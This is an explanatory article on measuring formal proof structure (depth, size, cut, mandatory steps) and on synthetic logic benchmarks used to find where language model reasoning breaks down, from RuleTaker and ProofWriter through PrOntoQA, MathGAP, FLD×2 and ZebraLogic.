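# Using Formal Proof Structure to Find Where Language Model Reasoning Breaks Down

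## What are proof depth, rule type and cut?

Deductive reasoning draws conclusions that must be true if the statements they rest on are true. A formal proof lists every step of such reasoning and names the rule that permits each one, so a computer can check the whole proof. Researchers can also measure a proof's structure by counting its steps, tracing which steps depend on others, and listing the rules it uses. They use these measurements to study large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. They generate logic problems whose proofs they know, give the problems to a model, and look for the point at which its answers go wrong. They want to know whether the structure of the proof predicts the errors, or whether models simply do worse on longer texts.

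### One small proof

In a deduction problem, the task is to decide whether a conclusion follows from a set of premises, which are statements assumed to be true. A rule of inference is a pattern for deriving a new statement from earlier ones. The best known rule, modus ponens, lets you infer B from A and "if A then B". Logicians write "if A then B" as A→B and "A and B" as A∧B.

Take the premises p, p→q, p→r and (q∧r)→s. A reader who dislikes bare letters can let p stand for "the alarm rang", q for "the guard woke", r for "the dog barked" and s for "the thief fled". The task is to derive s, and four steps do it:

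1. From p and p→q, infer q.
2. From p and p→r, infer r.
3. From q and r, infer q∧r.
4. From q∧r and (q∧r)→s, infer s.

We can draw this as a tree with s at the bottom. The two statements that step 4 combined, q∧r and (q∧r)→s, go directly above s. The branch with (q∧r)→s ends there because that statement is a premise. The statements q and r go above q∧r. Then p and p→q go above q, and p and p→r go above r.

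Proof size is the total number of rule applications, here 4. Proof depth is the number of steps on the longest path from a premise to the conclusion, here 3 (p to q, q to q∧r, and q∧r to s). The numbers differ because steps 1 and 2 don't depend on each other, so together they add two to the size but only one to the depth.

Surface length is the amount of text, measured in premises, lines or tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads). Adding the premise t→u, "if it rained, the match stopped", increases the number of premises from four to five, but the proof of s still has size 4 and depth 3. A premise that the proof does not need, such as t→u, is called a distractor. Distractors need to be chosen carefully, because a premise like p→s would also look like harmless filler but would allow a one-step proof of s.

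A problem can have many proofs, so *Certify What You Plant* (Juran, Kachler and Sileo, 2026) defines a problem's minimum depth as the height of its shallowest derivation, and its minimum size as the fewest rule applications in any proof. Both numbers depend on which rules are allowed. Adding a rule that derives s directly from q, r and (q∧r)→s would reduce the example to depth 2 and size 3. Juran and colleagues prove that adding sound rules never raises either minimum. A depth of 5 therefore means little without the list of allowed rules. The ranking of problems by minimum depth depends less on the rules. When Juran and colleagues fused pairs of steps into single rules, the ranking hardly changed, with a rank correlation of 0.98.

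### Natural deduction and its subproofs

The rules in the example belong to natural deduction, a type of system that Gerhard Gentzen and Stanisław Jaśkowski described independently in 1934. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Development of Proof Theory*, Gentzen set out to analyse mathematical proofs as they occur in practice, and his first observation was that mathematicians make claims under assumptions rather than starting from logical axioms.

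His system pairs introduction rules, which give a way to derive a statement of a certain form, with elimination rules, which give a way to use one. Step 3 above is ∧-introduction. Steps 1, 2 and 4 are →-elimination, the system's name for modus ponens. Other rules include ∧-elimination, which lets us infer q from q∧r, and ∨-introduction, which lets us infer A∨B ("A or B") from A alone.

Some rules require a subproof, which is a part of the proof that relies on a temporary assumption. To prove p→s, for example, one assumes p, derives s, and then concludes p→s. This last step discharges the assumption, so nothing after it depends on p being true. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Deduction Systems in Logic* (2021), most writers on the topic regard the subproof as the feature that distinguishes natural deduction from other methods of proof.

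The running example fits inside three familiar kinds of argument that use subproofs. Drop p from the premises, keep the other three, and proceed as follows (¬ means "not"):

| Kind of argument | Extra premise | Conclusion | Closing rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional proof | none | p→s | →-introduction |
| Proof by cases | p∨s | s | ∨-elimination |
| Proof by contradiction | ¬s | ¬p | ¬-introduction |

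Each row assumes p, repeats steps 1 to 4, and adds one closing step. (The proof by cases also has a branch that assumes s, which gives s immediately.) So all three proofs have size 5 and depth 4, but they differ in rule type, the kind of inference a step makes. If a model got the conditional proof right and the proof by cases wrong, depth and size could not explain the difference, so researchers also record rule type.

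Size and depth also depend on which version of the rules is used. Gentzen's own rules handle a contradiction in two steps, first inferring an "absurd proposition" from s and ¬s, and then inferring ¬p. Under his rules, the proof in the last row has size 6 and depth 5, although the argument is the same.

### Trees and graphs

The letter p appears twice in the tree for s, but this doesn't increase the proof's size because stating a premise takes no step. If p is instead derived from o and o→p, the step from o to p appears twice, because Gentzen's trees repeat the whole argument for a statement above each of its occurrences. The proof then has size 6. A graph can store p once, with arrows to q and r, which reduces the size to 5. The depth is 4 in both cases, because copying a branch makes no path longer.

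A proof can have far more steps as a tree than as a graph. We can chain ten copies of the example, using fresh letters each time, so that each copy's result takes the place of p in the next. The resulting proof has 40 steps as a graph but 4,092 as a tree, because each copy uses the previous result twice and a tree needs a separate proof for each use. Its depth is 30 in both formats.

People who measure proofs therefore have to specify which format they are counting in. *Finding Good Proofs for Description Logic Entailments Using Recursive Quality Measures* (Alrabbaa, Baader and colleagues, 2021) treats size, tree size and depth as separate measures for proofs in logics that describe categories and relations. It defines size as the number of statements in the graph, including premises, so the original proof of s has size 8, or 9 when it is written as a tree and p appears twice. Juran and colleagues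 define a proof as a set of rule applications, so it contains a repeated step only once.

The choice of measure also affects how easily a computer can find the answer. Alrabbaa and colleagues show that, given a manageable stock of possible steps, a program can quickly decide whether there is a proof below a certain depth or tree size. For size with sharing, the question is NP-complete, which means that nobody knows a method that stays fast as the stock grows. Sharing makes the problem harder because a larger proof of one statement may reduce the total size if another branch can reuse its steps. In a tree, the smallest proof of a statement always consists of the smallest proofs of the statements just above it. The audits by Juran and colleagues show a similar difference between depth and size. When a problem has too many proofs to enumerate, they can still report its minimum depth exactly,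 but for some datasets they can give only an upper bound on the minimum size.

Trees are still the standard way to represent proofs in proof theory. The historian of logic Jan von Plato suggests that the tree form was the central component of Gentzen's results on logical calculi, because it lets one join derivations and reorder the rules while keeping full control of the structure. The next theorem depends on those operations.

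### Lemmas and the cut rule

Mathematicians seldom prove a hard theorem in one sweep. They prove a lemma, an intermediate claim, and from then on treat it as known. The formal version of this habit is the cut rule. Gentzen stated it in a second system, the sequent calculus, in which every line carries its assumptions along. The line Γ ⊢ A reads "A follows from the assumptions in Γ". The cut rule is:

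From Γ ⊢ A and Δ, A ⊢ C, infer Γ, Δ ⊢ C.

Under the cut rule, if the assumptions Γ prove the lemma A, and A together with further assumptions Δ proves C, then Γ and Δ together prove C. In the running example, q∧r can serve as the lemma. The premises p, p→q and p→r prove q∧r, which together with (q∧r)→s proves s. The lemma does not appear in the final line, and cut is the only rule in the system that can remove a formula in this way.

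Gentzen's main theorem, now known as the cut elimination theorem, is that anything provable with cuts also has a cut-free proof. The theorem holds for classical logic and for intuitionistic logic, a stricter logic that does not assume every statement is either true or false.

Cuts can be removed by a procedure for rewriting proofs, and *Studying proof data with proof theory* (Aryal, 2026) gives a compact version. It starts with a cut whose lemma is A and which has no other cuts above it. One side of the proof above the cut proves A, and the other uses it. If the step just above the cut on either side doesn't involve A, the cut moves above that step. This repeats until the last step on one side builds A and the last step on the other takes it apart. If A is B∧D, one side has just proved B and D separately, and the other uses B and D. The cut on A can then be replaced with cuts on B and on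 D, without forming the conjunction. *Introduction to Proof Theory* (Girlando and Marin, 2023) summarizes the strategy as "Apply the cut on smaller formulas, until they disappear!"

The rewriting has to stop, because every move either makes the lemma smaller or keeps the lemma and shortens the proofs above the cut. A cut disappears when it reaches a trivial line of the form A ⊢ A, where it is redundant. In the running example, the proof with the lemma q∧r has five rule applications, including the cut. On the side that uses the lemma, q∧r comes from the trivial line q∧r ⊢ q∧r. Moving the cut up to that line eliminates it, and the proof of q∧r replaces the line, leaving four rule applications.

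The cut there added steps without saving any, because the proof used its lemma only once. When a proof uses a lemma repeatedly, removing the lemma can make the proof far longer.

Cut-free proofs have the subformula property: every formula in the proof is a formula, or part of one, from the line that the proof establishes. (With quantifiers such as "all" and "some", this holds up to the substitution of particular terms.) In the running example, only eight formulas can occur: the four premises, q, r, s and q∧r. With cut, the lemma may be any formula, even one that shares no letters with the problem. *An Introduction to Proof Theory* (Buss, 1998) explains how this affects a program that searches for proofs by working backwards from the conclusion. Without cuts, the search is fairly straightforward, but the proof may be too long to construct. A shorter proof may exist if cuts are allowed, but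 the program then has to find the right lemma among all possible formulas.

Natural deduction has no separate cut rule, but its proofs can contain detours, which are the same phenomenon. For example, one can prove p→s by the five-step conditional proof in the table, then apply it to the premise p to get s. This proof is correct, with size 6 and depth 5, but it introduces an arrow and then immediately eliminates it. Running the steps of the subproof directly on the premise p removes the detour and gives back the original proof, with size 4 and depth 3. *On the convergence of reduction-based and model-based methods in proof theory* (Dowek, 2023) defines a cut in natural deduction as this kind of pair, an introduction followed by an elimination. The normalization theorem, the counterpart of Gentzen's theorem, states that every detour can be removed, and proofs without detours also have the subformula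 property. Gentzen had a proof of the normalization theorem for intuitionistic logic by 1933, but he invented the sequent calculus because he could not see how to extend that proof to the classical system.

These theorems concern pure logic. They still apply to a test problem, because its premises can all be written as assumptions to the left of the ⊢ sign. They may not hold for theories that build extra principles into their rules. In a small example from Dowek, cut elimination fails when the rules let one replace P by P→R wherever it occurs.

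### Telling depth from length

If a model is given the premises p, p→q, q→r, r→s and s→t and asked whether q follows, the proof takes one step, so its depth is 1. If the model is asked about t instead, the proof takes four steps, each of which needs the result of the one before, so its depth is 4. The two problems differ by only one letter, so surface length can't distinguish them. People who test language models care about proof structure mainly for this reason. Alrabbaa and colleagues give a related reason for measuring depth: it reflects how much of a proof tree a human or machine checker must keep in memory at one time.

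None of this shows that deep problems are harder for language models. Juran and colleagues note that they can certify a problem's structure, but that its difficulty for a model has to be measured. Measuring the effect of depth is hard in practice because deeper problems usually need more premises and so contain more text. When accuracy falls, either the depth or the extra text could be the cause.

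The usual tool for separating two possible causes of a yes-or-no outcome is logistic regression. Let P be the probability of a correct answer. The method fits

log(P / (1 − P)) = a + b × depth + c × length

to the results. P / (1 − P) is the odds of a correct answer, and one extra level of depth multiplies the odds by e^b when length stays fixed. In a medical illustration from *Binary Response Analysis Using Logistic Regression in Dentistry*, the coefficient for age is 0.371 per ten years, so a patient ten years older has e^0.371, or about 1.45, times the odds of high blood sugar, other things equal.

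To estimate the effect of depth when length stays fixed, the data must contain problems of similar length and different depth. *Confounding and collinearity in regression analysis* (Johnston, Jones and Manley, 2017) explains that the coefficient for one predictor depends only on the variation that the other cannot account for. When the two rise together, the remaining variation may be little more than noise, and even a moderate overlap can invalidate the interpretation. In the paper's study of the 2015 British election, poorer constituencies gave more votes to the UK Independence Party when deprivation was the only predictor (a coefficient of 0.23). Adding the share of adults with few qualifications reversed the sign of the deprivation coefficient (−0.41).

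*Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog* (Al-Negheimish, Ilieva and Kim, 2026) shows how hard it can be to separate the effect of proof depth from that of text length. It tests language models on small programs in Prolog, a programming language based on logic, that contain only the rules and facts the proof needs. In a logistic regression on the answers of four models, longer text predicted more errors (a coefficient of −1.48), while depth had no significant effect (−0.15). But depth and length had a correlation of 0.97. A correlation that high inflates the variance of each estimate about seventeenfold (1/(1 − 0.97²)), so the split between the two coefficients was close to arbitrary.

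Further statistical analysis would not have fixed those data. Al-Negheimish and colleagues instead generated new problems and asked questions of different depth about the same text, as one can ask about q or t in the chain above. The correlation between length and depth fell to practically zero, and both coefficients were now clearly negative, −0.54 for length and −0.36 for depth. However, a shallow question about a long text turns most of that text into distractors, so the share of useful premises now rises with depth.

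## What did the first tests with known proofs show?

To find where a model's reasoning breaks down, researchers need problems with known proofs. Textbooks contain some, but a model may have seen the solutions during training, and few exercises have proofs of a specific depth, such as exactly five steps. So researchers write programs, called generators, that produce as many new problems of this kind as they need.

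### Planting a proof

The most direct method is to build the proof before the problem. The generator starts from a conclusion, say s ("the thief fled") from the running example, and picks a step that could have produced it, here modus ponens from q∧r and (q∧r)→s. It does the same for q∧r and continues upwards until the tree reaches the depth the researcher set. The statements at the tips of the branches become the premises, here p, p→q, p→r and (q∧r)→s. The generator then adds distractors such as t→u, shuffles the list, and uses templates to turn each statement into English, so that p→q becomes "If the alarm rang, then the guard woke." The model gets the sentences and a question about s, and the researcher keeps the tree, which is the planted proof.

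A generator can also sample facts and rules at random, derive everything that follows from them, and then choose questions from the results. The program finds the proofs itself instead of starting from a planted one, and it can label each question with the depth of its shallowest proof. The earliest of the tests described here worked this way.

### RuleTaker: training on shallow proofs, testing on deep ones

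In *Transformers as Soft Reasoners over Language* (February 2020), Clark, Tafjord and Richardson of the Allen Institute for AI asked whether a neural network could learn to apply rules written in English. They generated sets of up to 16 facts and 9 rules, now known as the RuleTaker data. For example, "Bob is big", "Big people are rough" and "All rough people are green" together prove in two steps that Bob is green. Anything the facts and rules don't prove counts as false, which is called the closed-world assumption.

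They trained RoBERTa, a 2019 language model that is small by today's standards, to answer true or false without writing any reasoning. They trained five copies, each on problems up to a different depth, and tested all of them on problems up to depth 5. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Deepest training problems | Depth 2 | Depth 3 | Depth 4 | Depth 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 34.3 | 20.4 | 10.2 | 11.2 |
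| 1 | 36.8 | 23.1 | 11.4 | 12.3 |
| 2 | 98.8 | 71.1 | 43.4 | 37.2 |
| 3 | 98.8 | 98.5 | 98.8 | 97.6 |
| 5 | 98.4 | 98.8 | 99.2 | 99.8 |

The scores near 10% are far below the roughly 50% that guessing would give. Most of the deep questions are about provable statements, and the copy trained only on depth 0 had learned to answer "false" to anything the text didn't state outright. Surprisingly, the copy trained up to depth 3 (fourth row) gave near-perfect answers at depth 5, which suggested that the network had learned a general procedure for chaining rules. Clark and colleagues claimed only that the network could imitate the answers of a formal reasoner, and left open whether it was reasoning.

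One of their own checks supported that caution. They took questions with the answer "true" and deleted a sentence that every proof needed, so that the right answer became "false". The network changed its answer only 81% of the time, and in the other cases it still answered "true" even though no proof remained.

Wording also affected accuracy. When crowdworkers rewrote the facts and rules in freer English, the model trained on questions up to depth 5 scored 85.8% at depth 0 but 25.4% at depth 4. When Clark and colleagues added reworded problems to the training data of the model trained up to depth 3, it scored 90.1% at depth 4. So a steep drop in accuracy with depth could come from unfamiliar wording and largely disappear with training on it.

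RuleTaker's rule language can also express much harder problems than these. *Pushing the Limits of Rule Reasoning in Transformers through Natural Language Satisfiability* (2021) shows that checking whether a set of rules in this language is consistent is NP-complete, and builds hard cases from random 3SAT formulas, a standard source of difficult logic puzzles.

### Right answers with wrong proofs

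A true-or-false answer reveals little about how a network reached it. In *PROVER* (October 2020), Saha, Ghosh and colleagues trained RoBERTa on the same data to output a proof as well as an answer. Their system, PRover, has one part that picks the facts and rules in the proof, another that picks the arrows between them, and a third that gives the answer.

PRover's answers stayed about 99% correct at every depth. Its proofs were exactly right for 98.4% of questions at depth 0, but only 84.8% at depth 2 and 65.1% at depth 5.

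One wrong arrow fails the whole proof, and deeper proofs have more arrows to get wrong. On average, PRover found 6 of the 7 arrows in a depth-5 proof. If it had missed each arrow independently at that rate, only about a third of the proofs, (6/7)^7, would have been perfect. Nearly two thirds were, because PRover tended to miss several arrows at once in the proofs it got wrong.

*ProofWriter* (Tafjord, Dalvi Mishra and Clark, 2020) beat PRover's record about two months later, in December 2020. It trained a larger language model, T5, to write the proof out as text, and the model got 86.4% of the depth-5 proofs exactly right. The paper also compared two versions of the model. One writes the whole proof in one go. The other writes a single step, adds its conclusion to the list of facts, and repeats until nothing new follows, and then a program assembles the proof from the steps.

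After both versions had trained on problems up to depth 3, the version that writes everything at once produced a correct proof for 27.4% of depth-5 questions, and the step-by-step version did so for 87.8%. When the first version also trained on depth-5 problems, it reached 89.3%. The network could evidently write proofs of that depth, but it usually failed when they were deeper than any it had trained on. The step-by-step version avoided this problem because every step it wrote was a depth-1 proof.

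That version also had the advantage of not needing to select the next step, because it derived everything that followed from the facts before looking for the answer. Tafjord and colleagues call this inefficient and unguided. It works for twenty sentences, but each step adds to the list of facts, which can become too long for the model's input.

The ProofWriter dataset has stayed in use longer than the networks its creators trained on it. *LLMs Think with DAGs* (2026) uses its known proofs to look for traces of a proof's graph in a model's internal activity. But the dataset's depth labels should be interpreted carefully. Some questions have more than 3,000 proofs, and a later audit, covered in the next section, checked how deep the problems really are.

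### When a network learns the generator

RuleTaker's most striking result, generalization from depth 3 to depth 5, came from training and test problems produced by the same generator. *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, May 2022) tested what happens when the generator changes but the logic stays the same.

Zhang and colleagues used problems that contain only facts and rules of the form "if A and B, then C", with at most 30 different letters and a depth of at most 6. They wrote two programs to generate these problems. Rule-Priority samples facts and rules, then works out which statements are true, much as RuleTaker does. Label-Priority randomly decides which statements will be true, then samples facts and rules that fit. Both can produce every problem in the set, but in different proportions. They trained BERT, a 2018 language model, on hundreds of thousands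 of problems from one generator and tested it on problems from both. The table gives the percentage of correct answers by depth.

| Trained on | Tested on | Depth 1 | Depth 2 | Depth 3 | Depth 4 | Depth 5 | Depth 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-Priority | Rule-Priority | 99.8 | 99.7 | 99.3 | 98.3 | 97.5 | 95.5 |
| Rule-Priority | Label-Priority | 99.8 | 99.3 | 96.0 | 90.4 | 75.0 | 57.3 |
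| Label-Priority | Label-Priority | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.9 | 99.7 | 99.7 | 99.0 |
| Label-Priority | Rule-Priority | 66.9 | 53.0 | 54.2 | 59.5 | 65.6 | 69.2 |

A network that had learned the rules of logic would score the same on both generators. When these networks were trained on one generator and tested on the other, accuracy fell to 57.3% at depth 6 in one direction and 53.0% at depth 2 in the other. Training on a mixture of both didn't solve the problem. Accuracy at depth 6 was 95.6% on the mixture but 55.2% on a slightly altered version of Label-Priority.

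Zhang and colleagues set BERT's weights by hand so that each layer applies the rules once, and the resulting network solved every problem up to depth 10. BERT therefore has enough capacity to solve these problems, but training didn't find weights that do so.

The network learned statistical patterns from its training data. The more rules a problem has, the more statements can be proved from them, so a long list of rules makes "true" a good guess. The answer was "true" for 49.9% of Rule-Priority problems with 38 rules and 92.7% of those with 80. Zhang and colleagues then resampled the training data so that the number of rules no longer predicted the answer (for up to 80 rules). The retrained network did better on problems from the other generator, rising from 57.3% to 68.1% at depth 6, which is good evidence that it had been using the shortcut. But the fix required sampling about ten times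 as many problems, and there are many similar cues, such as the number of facts or the average length of a rule. Balancing several at once quickly becomes impractical.

In the last row of the table, accuracy *rises* between depth 2 and depth 6, so a researcher with only that row would conclude that deeper problems are easier. A curve of accuracy against depth therefore depends on both the network and the generator, and using a second generator for the same logic is one way to find out how much each contributes. RuleTaker contained an early hint of this. On a hand-written set of rules about electrical circuits, the copy trained to depth 1 scored 97.5% and the copy trained to depth 5 only 76.7%, mostly because of a kind of false statement that the generator had rarely produced.

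Large language models that solve a problem from a short prompt haven't trained on a hundred thousand problems from the same generator, so they have had less chance to learn its statistical patterns. The next test showed that they can still use a shortcut that is visible in the text.

### Scoring each written step

By 2022, models could write out their reasoning before answering, a practice known as chain of thought. That October, *Language Models Are Greedy Reasoners* (Saparov and He, 2022) introduced PrOntoQA, a test that checks this reasoning sentence by sentence. Its generator first builds a chain of categories, such as cats, carnivores and mammals, and gives some of them properties. It then picks a starting category, puts an individual in it ("Fae is a cat") and moves up the chain for one, three or five steps. These steps form the planted proof, which is the only proof the problem has.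 Most of the problems use invented words like "wumpus", so that a model can't rely on facts about cats from its training data.

InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, got almost every answer right on the first version, which had no distractors. It didn't need the proof to do this, because if the question was whether Sally is a vertebrate, it only had to find the one sentence that mentioned vertebrates and check whether it contained "is" or "is not". Saparov and He removed this shortcut by adding a distractor, a sentence about an unrelated category such as "Every insect is not a vertebrate".

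Because the generator writes its sentences with a simple grammar, a program can run the grammar in reverse and turn each sentence of the model's reasoning back into logic. It then judges the step in three respects. Validity is whether the step follows from what came before, atomicity is whether it takes exactly one application of a rule, and utility is whether it leads towards the goal. Suppose that Fae is a cat, cats are carnivores, carnivores are mammals, carnivores are not herbivorous, and the task is to show that Fae is not herbivorous:

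| Step the model writes | Judgement |
|---|---|
| Fae is a cat, so Fae is a carnivore | Valid, atomic and useful |
| Fae is a cat, so Fae is not herbivorous | Valid, but not atomic, because it skips "Fae is a carnivore" |
| Fae is a carnivore, so Fae is a mammal | Valid and atomic, but misleading |
| Cats are mammals | Broadly valid: true, but it needs a rule that the reference proofs don't use |
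| Carnivores are cats | Invalid |

A proof counts as correct if some path of acceptable steps leads from the premises to the conclusion, so a model can write steps outside that path and still produce a correct proof.

On the five-step problems with invented words, 93.2% of InstructGPT's steps were strictly valid, meaning they followed by the rules of the reference proofs, and only 5.9% were invalid. But when the sentences appeared in the reverse of the order the proof needed, only 54.5% of its proofs were correct. Saparov and He found that failed proofs most often first departed from the reference proof with a valid step that did not lead toward the conclusion.

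In one example, the question is whether Alex is hot, and the model correctly derives "Alex is a dumpus". The text states that dumpuses are not hot, so one more step would finish the proof. Instead, the model continues up the chain to "vumpus" and then "numpus", where the chain ends. It then writes "Numpuses are jompuses", which isn't in the text, follows that back to where it began, and answers "True". The invalid step is the easiest error to notice, but the model first went wrong three sentences earlier, when it took a valid step that led away from the proof.

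Smaller models' first error was more often an invalid or skipped step. As models grew, their steps became sound, and choosing between sound steps became the main weakness. Saparov and He tried two remedies on 100 problems each. Sampling 40 attempts and keeping the proof with the most support gave 56% correct proofs. Showing the model examples of a search that backs out of dead ends gave 55%. Neither differs meaningfully from 54.5%.

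Two comparisons in PrOntoQA help show whether the errors come from the proof's structure or from the text. Five-step problems were easier when the sentences followed the order of the proof than when they reversed it, although the proof and the amount of text were the same. With real categories and true statements, accuracy didn't drop between three steps and five, because the model could skip steps using what it already knew. The effect of depth therefore depended on sentence order and prior knowledge, which aren't part of a proof tree. PrOntoQA uses only modus ponens, but its successor, PrOntoQA-OOD, includes other deduction rules.

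InstructGPT is long obsolete. Current models do far harder mathematics, and researchers now test them on single steps of it too. *ProofGap* (2026) splits textbook solutions to 3,015 exercises in mathematical analysis into 26,116 steps and asks models for a formal proof of each, which a program can check. Because the steps are given, this tests whether a model can prove each one but not whether it can choose the steps itself, which InstructGPT did badly.

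### MathGAP and the shape of the tree

All these tests mainly vary depth. *MathGAP* (Opedal, Shirakami and colleagues, 2024) also varied other properties, using arithmetic word problems of the kind children solve at school. The researchers, who presented the work at the machine learning conference ICLR in April 2025, were partly responding to contamination. Models had already seen many of the standard test problems during training, whereas a generator can always make new ones.

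MathGAP is the purest example of planting. Its generator samples a proof tree and writes the leaves as the sentences of a problem. A simple problem might read, "Ann has 5 apples. Ben has 3 more apples than Ann. Cal has 2 more apples than Ben. How many apples does Cal have?" The proof has depth 2, and each further comparison adds a level. Adding up the apples of more people makes the tree wider instead. The generator can also reorder the sentences without changing the tree.

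The shape of the tree is the most interesting setting. In the apple problem, each step combines one earlier result with one sentence from the text, so the proof is a chain, which Opedal and colleagues call linear. In a nonlinear proof, some steps combine two results that both had to be worked out, like the step from q and r to q∧r in the running example. The solver has to keep the result of one branch while it works out the other, before combining them.

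Each set had 400 problems. Accuracy fell as the proof trees became deeper and wider, and it also changed with sentence order. Nonlinear problems were the hardest, with accuracy approaching zero as depth increased. Models have improved greatly since then, so the problems that the tested models failed may no longer be hard.

The finding about shape may partly reflect problem size, and testing newer models doesn't rule this out. If every step takes two inputs, a linear proof of depth 6 has 7 premises, but a nonlinear one can have as many as 64. A nonlinear problem can therefore be much longer and require many more calculations than a linear one of the same depth. Either difference could lower accuracy, even if combining two branches were no harder than following one.

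## Does a problem labelled five steps deep need five steps?

When a generator plants a five-step proof, we know that five steps are enough to solve the problem, but not that five are necessary. The problem may have a shorter proof that the generator didn't check for, or several proofs with no step in common, so a model that finds the answer may have done much less reasoning than the label suggests. In November 2026 Juran and colleagues audited eight datasets to see which steps their problems require. They also built a generator that makes every planted step unavoidable.

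### One chain, 42 proofs

In their simplest example, the premises are a, a→b, b→c, c→d, d→e and e→f, and the goal is to prove f. The planted proof applies modus ponens five times, deriving b, c, d, e and f. A step is mandatory if that rule application occurs in every proof of the conclusion. If modus ponens is the only rule, no other proof exists, so all five steps are mandatory.

Now add a second rule, hypothetical syllogism, which chains two implications: from A→B and B→C, infer A→C. A reasoner can merge a→b and b→c into a→c, and so get from a to c without ever deriving b. To count the proofs this allows, write the premises in a row:

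a, a→b, b→c, c→d, d→e, e→f

Each rule merges two neighbouring statements in the row into one. Modus ponens turns a and a→b into b, and hypothetical syllogism turns a→b and b→c into a→c. After five merges, only f remains. Each proof therefore corresponds to one way of bracketing the row.

Let W(n) be the number of ways to bracket a row of n statements. The last merge joins a left block to a right block, and we can bracket each block independently, so

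W(6) = W(1)W(5) + W(2)W(4) + W(3)W(3) + W(4)W(2) + W(5)W(1).

The same reasoning gives W(1) = 1, W(2) = 1, W(3) = 2, W(4) = 5 and W(5) = 14. Hence W(6) = 14 + 5 + 4 + 5 + 14 = 42. (Mathematicians call these the Catalan numbers.)

None of the five planted steps occurs in all 42 proofs. The first step, from a to b, and the last, from e to f, each occur in 14. The three steps in between occur in 5, 4 and 5, so a proof contains one planted step on average. Even the last step is avoidable, because f also follows from a and a→f, which counts as a different step.

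All 42 proofs still have five steps, but some are shallower than the planted one. For example, we can build a proof of depth 3 by merging the row in pairs to get b, b→d and d→f, then merging b with b→d to get d, and finally merging d with d→f to get f.

| Rules allowed | Smallest proof | Shallowest proof | Mandatory steps | Minimal proofs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modus ponens | 5 steps | Depth 5 | 5 | 1 |
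| Modus ponens and hypothetical syllogism | 5 steps | Depth 3 | 0 | 42 |

A proof is minimal if leaving out any step breaks it. Once the second rule is available, a label of "5" can't be correct for all of these columns.

### Testing whether a step is mandatory

The program by Juran and colleagues finds the mandatory steps without listing every proof. It first derives everything that follows from the premises and picks one proof of the conclusion. It then forbids one step of that proof, derives everything again, and checks whether the conclusion still appears. If it doesn't, the step is mandatory. The program only has to repeat this test for the steps of this one proof, because a mandatory step occurs in every proof. To keep the derivations finite, it uses a limited set of formulas built from the parts of the problem.

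In the example about the thief, forbidding the step from p and p→q to q leaves no way to derive q. Without q, neither q∧r nor s can be derived, so the step is mandatory. In the chain from a to f, forbidding the step from a and a→b to b doesn't prevent deriving f if hypothetical syllogism is available, because f can still be reached through a→c.

Whether a step is mandatory depends on which rules are allowed. Adding a sound rule leaves every old proof valid and may create new ones, so an avoidable step stays avoidable, but a mandatory step may become avoidable. A finding that a step is avoidable therefore applies to anyone who has the listed rules, even if they also use others. A finding that a step is mandatory may not apply once other rules are allowed.

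Juran and colleagues compare datasets by their forced share, the number of mandatory steps divided by the size of the smallest proof. They sum both numbers over all the problems before dividing, and leave out problems whose conclusion is already a premise.

A problem with no mandatory steps can still be hard. It might have two separate ten-step proofs, and a solver would have to complete one of them. Juran and colleagues call such a problem over-determined if different sets of premises are each enough to prove the answer. For example, suppose a problem states p, p→q, q→s, o, o→r and r→s. The first three premises prove s, and so do the last three.

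The chain from a to f is different, because f becomes unprovable if we delete any premise. Its proofs all use the same premises and only combine them in different orders, so Juran and colleagues call it re-routed. Changing the rules can remove re-routing, as dropping hypothetical syllogism does here. But over-determination depends only on what the premises imply, so it is the same under any set of rules that can prove everything they imply.

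### How FLD×2 and ZebraLogic make their problems

*Enhancing Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs via Principled Synthetic Logic Corpus* (Morishita, Morio and colleagues, 2024) introduced FLD×2, a set of 110,000 problems for training and testing language models in logic. The generator starts with a randomly chosen rule, which it treats as a small tree. It then picks another rule that can take the tree's conclusion as a premise, attaches it at the bottom, and repeats this until the tree is deep enough. Finally, it adds side branches by attaching rules above the leaves. The problems have up to eight steps.

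The generator replaces the letters with random content from a vocabulary of about 100,000 words, so that a model can't rely on world knowledge. It also adds up to 20 distractors that resemble real premises. For example, alongside F→H it may add (F∧G)→H, which is useless unless G can be established. When Morishita and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-70B on 100,000 of the problems, its average score on 31 other benchmarks rose from 60.0 to 64.4.

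However, this procedure doesn't check whether a problem has other proofs. FLD×2 uses about 50 rules, including hypothetical syllogism, which gave the chain its 42 proofs, and contraposition, which turns A→B into ¬B→¬A and makes further proofs possible.

*ZebraLogic* (Lin, Le Bras and colleagues, 2025) builds each puzzle from a solution chosen in advance, rather than from a proof. Each of its 1,000 puzzles has two to six houses, and the task is to work out who lives in each one and details such as their drink and hobby. The generator fills in a grid of houses and attributes at random and lists clues that are true of it, such as "Arnold is not in the first house". It then deletes clues at random, using a solver to check that the remaining ones still allow only one solution, and stops when no more can be deleted. *ZebraLogic* scores models on complete puzzles and on single cells of the grid.

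The audit also covered ProofWriter and Blocksworld, a planning task in which the solver rearranges stacks of blocks. A move in Blocksworld counts as mandatory if every successful plan contains it.

### What the problems require

Juran and colleagues translated each dataset's own formulas into one of their rule systems, then checked the translation by deriving the labels again. The derived labels matched the originals for all 11,376 true-or-false questions from ProofWriter. The FLD×2 labels also matched a solver's results on all 455 problems they sampled. The table gives averages per problem.

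| Problems | Stated depth | Shallowest proof | Smallest proof | Mandatory steps | Forced share | No mandatory step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofWriter, depth 5 | 5 | 5.00 | 5.05 | 4.74 | 94% | 0.7% |
| FLD×2, depth 5 | 5 | 2.38 | 3.08 | 2.08 | 68% | 18% |
| ZebraLogic cells | None | 2.79 | At most 3.48 | 0.84 | At least 22% | 71% |
| Blocksworld plans | None | 7.6 | 7.6 | 6.3 | 84% | 0% |

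ProofWriter's labels are largely accurate. The dataset defines depth as the depth of the shallowest proof, so the match in that column mainly confirms that the audit program works. The 4.74 figure is more interesting because it shows that a solver can avoid hardly any of the steps. Some ProofWriter questions have thousands of proofs, but those proofs can share most of their steps.

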